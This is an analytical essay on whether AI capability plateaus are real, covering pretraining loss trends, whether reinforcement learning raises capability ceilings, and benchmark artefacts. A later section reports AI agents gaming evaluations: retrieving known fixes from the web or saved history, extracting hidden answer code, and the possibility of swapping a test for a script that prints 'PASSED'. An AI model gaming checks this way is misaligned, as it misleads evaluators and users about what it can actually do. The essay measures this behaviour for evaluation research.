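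Epoch AI's published scores broadly support this. OpenAI's best model gained about 3 points between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then nearly 7 points five weeks later with o1-preview. Anthropic's scores rose much more evenly at first:

| From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 12 |
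| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The last figure depends heavily on which model the series ends with. If it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the rate is 16 points a year, barely above the earlier rate.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, provides more evidence for the later break. It estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

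*Shortform* suggests a simpler cause, which is that the gain from large-scale reasoning training may have reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not yet good enough to help much. If research by AI had added a second acceleration to the first, one of the companies should have sped up twice.

That objection is reasonable, but some of the benefit had reached Anthropic well before its supposed break. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above its predecessor of four months earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

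### Pretraining speeds up

This left open whether pretraining itself had reached a plateau. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which bears directly on the question because it gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. It also proposes that developers use this measure to agree on shared safety limits.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model some text it has not seen, and note the probability pᵢ that it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms:

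loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

A loss of 0.90 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−0.90), or about 41%. OpenAI measured all its models on the same private sample of its own code.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Of the models in between, only GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss. This evidence suggests that the 2024 reports were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, but they were a poor guide to what its models would soon be able to do.

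Raschka reads the same chart as showing that pretraining never plateaued. GPT-4.5 is evidence for this, because a larger run did reduce the loss in early 2025. The chart plots loss against release date, so a flat stretch may only mean that a company was not releasing models with much better pretraining. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute. Until OpenAI publishes that plot, nobody can tell from the chart whether extra compute had stopped reducing the loss or OpenAI had stopped using it well.

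Then the loss began to fall quickly. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the data. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal one. With t in years, the fit amounts to

loss = a − 0.022·t − 0.134·max(0, t − τ)

where a is the starting level and τ is the date of the break, which the fit places in February 2026. Before τ the last term is zero and the loss falls by 0.022 a year. Afterwards the two rates add up to 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, four years of progress would reduce the loss by 0.088. At the new rate, that takes less than seven months.

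The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The second segment covers less than a year and only a few models, and the break date was estimated from the same data, so extrapolating its steep trend is no safer than extrapolating a flat one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

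### Competing explanations for the faster fall

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even when the model has not got worse. Tokens 5% longer would add about 0.045 to a loss of 0.90, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. This could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the graph's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the pattern.

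In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then solving its problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results all at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, while the largest training runs take three or four. That leaves time for several overlapping increases in scale, using computing power that OpenAI had built up in the meantime. gw considers this the explanation that others should be judged against, and faults METR for leaving it out.

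The timing of the early recovery supports gw. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. So the first few months of rapid improvement only brought OpenAI's released models back to a level it had reached 14 months earlier. The later models went well beyond that level. A backlog of research and computing could also explain this, but so could new methods or AI's help in finding them.

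Future measurements should help separate these causes. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fall in loss should continue or get faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

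Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The heights of the two curves are not comparable because each company used its own data. But the difference in shape somewhat favours gw's account, since a company that had fallen less far behind would have less catching up to do.

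Better methods mattered at Anthropic, as well as larger runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. An outside analyst plotting Claude's scores against estimated compute would therefore have overestimated the compute.

### Why the indices show no second break

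Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in early 2026, though benchmark scores might be expected to rise faster if pretraining has improved so much faster. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two kinds of progress at OpenAI may have shifted over time. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so the indices measure the combined effect of the two.

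Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, better use of tokens might have supplied 13 of those points and pretraining 2, while in 2026 the split might have been 8 and 7. The index would have risen at the same rate even though pretraining's contribution had more than tripled.

The explanation requires one kind of progress to slow just as the other sped up, which would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one to the other. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Noise in the indices is another possibility, but a doubling in speed should have been visible by now, since Epoch AI could reliably detect one within two or three months in simulations. The loss might also matter less for benchmark scores than people assume, or its effects might take longer to appear.

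Tests that don't allow written reasoning could help determine whether the METR researchers are right. If they are right, scores on such tests should have started rising faster in 2026, because a model that must answer immediately cannot gain from using more tokens. The measurements by Ward and colleagues ended with GPT-5.5, too early to show such a change.

The earlier record already shows that the two kinds of progress can separate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

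| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss changed by at most 0.002, while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Anyone who used OpenAI's flat loss curve in 2024 to estimate a ceiling on capability would have missed most of what o3 could do, including its scores on the ARC puzzles.

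## Whether reinforcement learning raises the ceiling or only reaches it sooner

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it can already find, an evaluator can estimate what the training will achieve by sampling the starting model many times, but if the training adds abilities, this sampling will not show the trained model's limit. Once training has begun, a developer can also predict the result by fitting a curve to performance during the run, which has worked better than fitting one to a series of model releases.

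### Predicting a long run from its first half

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train models, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training. They then fitted the average pass rate R to the training compute C with

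R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the fitted ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how quickly it approaches the ceiling. The curve is again logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute, except that it rises from R₀ instead of zero.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unsteady first 1,500, gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the predicted curve closely. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error of about two points in the ceiling. The choice of formula mattered more. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% on the same data and 74% when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid gave 64.5% both times.

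This forecast was easier than it sounds, because Khatri and colleagues were predicting the end of a curve that was far past its midpoint, where a logistic fit should do well. The fitted midpoint was about 10,900 GPU-hours and B was 1.7, so the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the ceiling cannot be estimated reliably from runs too short to level off. Most of its own runs were that short, so it fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute and estimated no ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same sigmoid to a model that practises on synthetic problems, but only as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe a true asymptote.

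### Which changes moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues also compared training recipes, meaning the full set of choices behind a run. Several changes moved A by more than the two-point error:

| Change | Fitted ceiling before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers during training (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 61% | 64.5% |
| Larger training batches | 61% | 64.5% |
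| A larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 61% | 71% |

Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates, also raised A substantially. Other choices, such as how to scale rewards and average the loss, mainly changed B.

The same change could raise the ceiling or only speed up progress towards it, depending on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling of an early recipe by nine points, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their best choices. Returning to the older loss function in that final recipe left the ceiling (A) about the same and lowered the efficiency exponent (B) from 2.01 to 1.77.

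Early results could also favour the recipe with the lower ceiling. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so a comparison at 5,000 hours would have favoured shorter answers.

The curve therefore predicted well within one recipe, but its ceiling did not apply to another. A developer who trained at ordinary numerical precision and estimated a ceiling of 52% could have been right about that recipe, even though changing the number format would have raised the ceiling by nine points.

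All these ceilings are for a single attempt, so they don't show whether the trained model solves problems the starting model could never solve or only solves the same ones more reliably.

### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how many problems models solved within k attempts (pass@k) before and after training. The trained models solved more with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

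For example, suppose a test has two tasks, and training raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 90% on the first but lowers it from 2% to 0% on the second.

| Attempts per task | Average before training | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt. But it can no longer solve the second task, however many attempts it gets, and the starting model scores higher when both are given fourteen or more.

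Yue and colleagues saw this pattern develop during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and a version another team had trained solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones.

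By contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts. They limited their claim to current methods and left open whether much longer training could overtake the base model.

### Longer and more varied training

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that each reply to Yue and colleagues changes a different experimental condition. ProRL, an NVIDIA project, changed the length and variety of the training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the model exploring, they penalised it for drifting too far from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. The team reported that the trained model found solutions that the starting model could not, especially on puzzles where the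 starting model did badly.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested the released ProRL models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. Four of ProRL's eight authors took part in this study. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Some questions would switch in each direction by chance, because a very rare success may appear in one set of samples and not in the next, but chance would not produce such an uneven split.

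Most of ProRL's improvement came from solving problems in fewer attempts. On one graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. However, ProRL kept its lead on three other tasks, including the planning puzzle BoxNet, even at the largest number of attempts tested.

The losses were smaller in bigger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is therefore strongest for small models.

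### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve 64% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and nearly all of them in 8,192. In the ProRL comparison, the starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with 8,192 attempts, and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. Random guessing would have scored higher than both models, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a difference in reasoning.

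Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The base model could not have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended.

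The stricter measure made less difference on other problem sets. Both models could solve most problems in two easier sets within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Another language model graded the reasoning and can make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of its hardest decisions themselves.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing. They took the 25 school word problems that it solved least often, read the solutions that reached the correct answer, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of the six they could judge. More importantly, they saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. Guessing probably explains much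 of the AIME result but not the whole pattern.

### Problems that the starting model never solves

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a 2010 computer game, Manufactoria, into programming puzzles with a new syntax, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. After training on other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100.

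Pass/fail rewards alone did not achieve this, because the model had no successes to learn from. Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. The model improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to pass/fail rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its score rose suddenly to nearly 100%. A sigmoid fitted during those 450 steps could have put the ceiling close to zero.

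The 12,800 failures before training imply an average success rate below roughly 0.02%, but not necessarily zero, so millions of attempts might have produced a solution. Still, an evaluator using any ordinary number of samples would have wrongly forecast failure. The result covers one narrow family of puzzles, and models trained on a related set of simulation problems did badly when a problem needed a qualitatively different kind of solution.

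*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found a milder version of this on ordinary mathematics. During standard training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others, so the total could fall. Some of the gains may be luck, since the base model would probably have solved a few of the same problems in another 256 attempts. But training only on the hardest group of problems raised the total above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

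Reinforcement learning may add more abilities when a model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 when allowed 64 attempts at each, and the starting model solved 77. The trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

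After training, the model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues say that the expansion is specific to questions that need dependent searches, but the model also gained five and lost one among questions that needed two independent searches. Pooling the two sets gives ten gained and two lost, which is better evidence that training with a tool expanded what the model could solve.

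### How sharpening can produce new results

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at steps it can already do, which makes long chains of steps possible. Because errors accumulate, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% lifts the chance of solving a 100-step problem from about one in 38,000 to 37%. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new step.

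*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results that fit this account. The team trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) with 1,024 attempts usually fell on mathematics but rose on BoxNet, a puzzle the starting models rarely solved. The Qwen model's BoxNet coverage rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. ProRL had kept its lead on BoxNet, so two separate projects now support a gain there.

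The Qwen model's coverage of programming contest problems also depended on the training data, moving in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the opposite direction after training on both mathematics and programming.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the Qwen model used before and after training. They collected 16 solutions from each version for each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its solutions used a method that the base model had not used on that question. On one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster search.

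Sixteen samples are too few to show that a method was absent. If the base model used it 5% of the time, it would be missing from all 16 samples 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that training invented these methods. In their mathematical model, training can only make existing strategies more or less likely, but that is enough to raise or lower coverage at a fixed number of attempts. A rise in coverage at 1,024 attempts is therefore progress in practice, but it does not prove that the model learned a new strategy.

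### What an evaluator can infer from the starting model

The starting model's score with many attempts is an upper bound on what reinforcement learning will achieve if Yue and colleagues are right, but not if the replies to their paper are. Most evaluators only need to forecast how well the trained model will do in one attempt, which is a narrower question than the one in dispute.

| Task | Starting model, many attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
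|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (Yue and colleagues) | 69% (256 attempts) | 28% |
| Graph colouring (Wu and colleagues) | 100% (2,048 attempts) | 96% |
| BoxNet (Cheng and colleagues) | 34% (1,024 attempts) | 10% |
| Manufactoria (Sun and colleagues) | 0% (128 attempts) | about 100% |

The bound held on the first three tasks, including BoxNet, where training had widened coverage, but failed completely on Manufactoria. On those three tasks, it was too loose to be a good forecast, since the trained model ended up 4 to 41 points below it.

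If a model succeeds at a dangerous task even once in several hundred attempts, and an automatic check can recognise the success, reinforcement learning may well make the model succeed routinely. The evaluator learns much less if the model never succeeds, because training with partial credit or easier practice tasks could still teach it the task.

Yue and colleagues themselves say the bound doesn't apply to distillation, so someone could exceed it by training the model on a stronger model's solutions. The sampling is also expensive for agents. At the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 for a long run, 256 attempts would cost about $2,560 per task.

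Forecasting from pretraining loss may take less compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and that loss predicted those scores better than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. Such a forecast still requires results from other models trained with the same recipe, and it would not account for gains from a better recipe.

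All the coverage comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparisons on such systems because the leading companies do not release their models as they were before reinforcement learning.

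## Telling a real break from an apparent one

A higher score that seems to break a plateau can be misleading, just as the plateau itself can. The model may have seen the answers in training, its developers may have tuned their method to the test, or it may have passed the check without doing the task. A report can also present the best of many runs as typical, or omit the resources the gain required.

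### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in the training data. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school word problems on which written reasoning had raised PaLM's score by 39 points. They paid people to write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models.

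A fall in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the two sets were matched on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, other people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
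|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 |

Each change has a standard error of one to two points. Several small open models clearly did worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well or better. The largest drop is only about a fifth of PaLM's gain from written reasoning, although Zhang and colleagues did not test PaLM.

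A drop can have causes other than memorised answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems could be harder in some unmeasured way, or that a model could have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions. The check also depends on how the model is prompted. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K and about three points higher on GSM1k. With a different prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The standard prompt had hidden both the drop and most of the model's ability.

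Matching a set of real software bugs with new ones is much harder, so OpenAI looked for correct solutions that a model could not have worked out from the task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results, which led the company to stop reporting scores on that benchmark in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the task description did not mention.

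Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter with a specific name that was not in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as scores had risen over the previous six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. In a separate check, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and reproduced details of both the description and the official fix.

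SWE-bench Verified could therefore show a false plateau or a false break from one. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, models without it would level off near 84%, and a model that remembered the fixes could score higher.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may have an innocent explanation, because some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes.

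If leaked answers were the main reason scores rise, benchmarks with public questions should saturate faster than those with private ones. Akhtar and colleagues found little difference between the two, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

### Methods tuned to the public questions

Developers can fit a method to a test even if the model never sees the answers, by trying many prompts, scaffolds or model versions on the public questions and keeping whatever scores best. Part of the resulting gain will not carry over to other questions, and testing on a hidden set shows how much. The specialised ARC system, for example, scored 18 points lower on the private puzzles than on the public ones.

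Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. One of these, Math-Shepherd, had probably not memorised GSM8K's questions, because it assigned their text a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring model passed on information about the correct reasoning. Choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score could have a similar effect.

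Math-Shepherd still solved 75% of the new problems, so most of its skill was real. A hidden test set also becomes less useful with use, because developers learn from every score which of their changes helped.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent with a command line can sometimes find the answer instead of working it out. Jain measured how often this happened on SWE-Bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding company Cursor. A second model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Usually the agent had found the fix on the web, but in 9% of runs it had searched the project's saved history, which included the later fix. When Jain removed the history and blocked most web access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

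The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. Opus 4.8 could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Marking every retrieved fix as a failure would have given a score of about 32%, far too low. Blocking retrieval and rerunning the test gives a much better estimate.

Cheating can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. These are Jain's results at maximum reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related set of tasks:

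| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Gain | about 15 points | about 6 points |

About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared under restricted access. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help, such as documentation, but Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, so that effect was probably small. OpenAI's models lost between 1 and 4 points.

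METR's time horizons have the same problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its usual scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the runs where it cheated gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, which is another reason not to fit a ceiling to the flat stretch at the end of its chart.

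Telling models not to cheat has limited effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as cheating. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that share by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks were built to tempt the agents, so cheating is probably less common on most tests. People cheat as well, and Terminal-Bench removed one company's agent from its leaderboard because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions.

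A benchmark gain can be inflated and still be partly real. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model had copied fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it could still solve only 237 of those with GitHub blocked. They repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and cut agents off from the network. They also began grading each fix in a fresh copy of the software. In the original set-up, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

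Under the new rules, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. The network was blocked, so the model could not have copied fixes from the web, but it could still have remembered some from training. Dan and colleagues also removed many unfair tasks and added missing requirements to others, so the difference between this score and 80.3% does not measure progress.

Repairing a test can produce an apparent break. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) fixed defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. A curve that joins scores from before and after such a repair will show a jump even if the models have not improved.

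### The best of many runs

Scores vary from run to run, so the best of several runs overstates how well a model usually does. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of ten runs will average nearly 58%. A developer who reports only the best run can show a gain of nearly eight points without having changed anything. The effect is smaller if the model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the others.

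Choosing the best attempt at each task raises the score even more. Project Naptime's headline result, for example, used the best of ten attempts. A score is suspect if the report omits the number of runs and attempts, or if an independent rerun scores lower.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), includes such a rerun. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, below the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. Two smaller versions scored 3.7 and 0.3 points below OpenAI's figures. CAIS used its own hardware and blocked access to known fixes, so the lower scores don't prove that OpenAI picked its best runs.

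Selection and luck can affect results more when a test is small. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of them raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

### Gains that cost more

Using more compute can produce a real break in a plateau, as Greenblatt did on the ARC puzzles with over 1,000 times the compute of earlier entries. But his result did not show that GPT-4o could solve the puzzles with the amount of compute those entries used.

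Higher scores often take more reasoning effort, which is easy to overlook. In Jain's restricted tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% at low effort and 82.0% at maximum. The older Opus 4.6 scored 76.1% at maximum, so Opus 4.8 can look worse or better than Opus 4.6 depending on the effort setting. With both at high effort, Opus 4.8 led by 4 points.

A fair report compares scores at equal spending, or plots score against cost. How much an expensive gain matters depends on the use. A company with thousands of routine repairs may be unable to afford it, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once might pay.

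### Dividing a gain between model and technique

Suppose a gain passes all these checks, but the developer changed the model and the technique at the same time. In this invented example, the score rises from 10% to 60%:

| | Old technique | New technique |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 15% |
| New model | 20% | 60% |

Changing both the model and the technique adds 50 points. If the model changes first, it adds 10 of those points and the technique adds 40; if the technique changes first, it adds 5 and the model adds 45. So the technique adds 40 points only for someone who already has the new model.

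Separately, the two changes add 10 and 5 points, which would take the score to 25%. The remaining 35 points are the interaction:

60 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 35

These points appear only when the new model and the new technique are combined, so neither can be credited with them alone. Splitting them equally credits the model with 27.5 points in total and the technique with 22.5, but the equal split is a convention rather than a measurement.

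An interaction can also come from the scale, since percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. Adding the two separate effects in log-odds, a scale without those limits, predicts a score of about 28%, still far below 60%, so the scale explains little of this interaction. PaLM showed a similar interaction on GSM8K, of about 40 points, between model size and written reasoning.

A scaffold can also help an older model more than a newer one. CAIS found that GPT-5 gained about 25 points when it moved from a plain command-line scaffold to Codex, while GPT-5.4 gained only 4. The measured progress between the two models is therefore about 21 points larger in the plain scaffold than in Codex.

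### Rerunning the old model

Developers often publish only the first and last scores, here 10% and 60%. With the new technique, the old model might have scored 55% or still only 10%, and the published scores are consistent with either. Evaluators should therefore rerun the old model with the new technique, giving it the same tools, token budget and number of attempts as the new model.

If the old model's score rises sharply, the earlier plateau was a limit of the technique, and any safety decision that relied on the low score needs to be reviewed.

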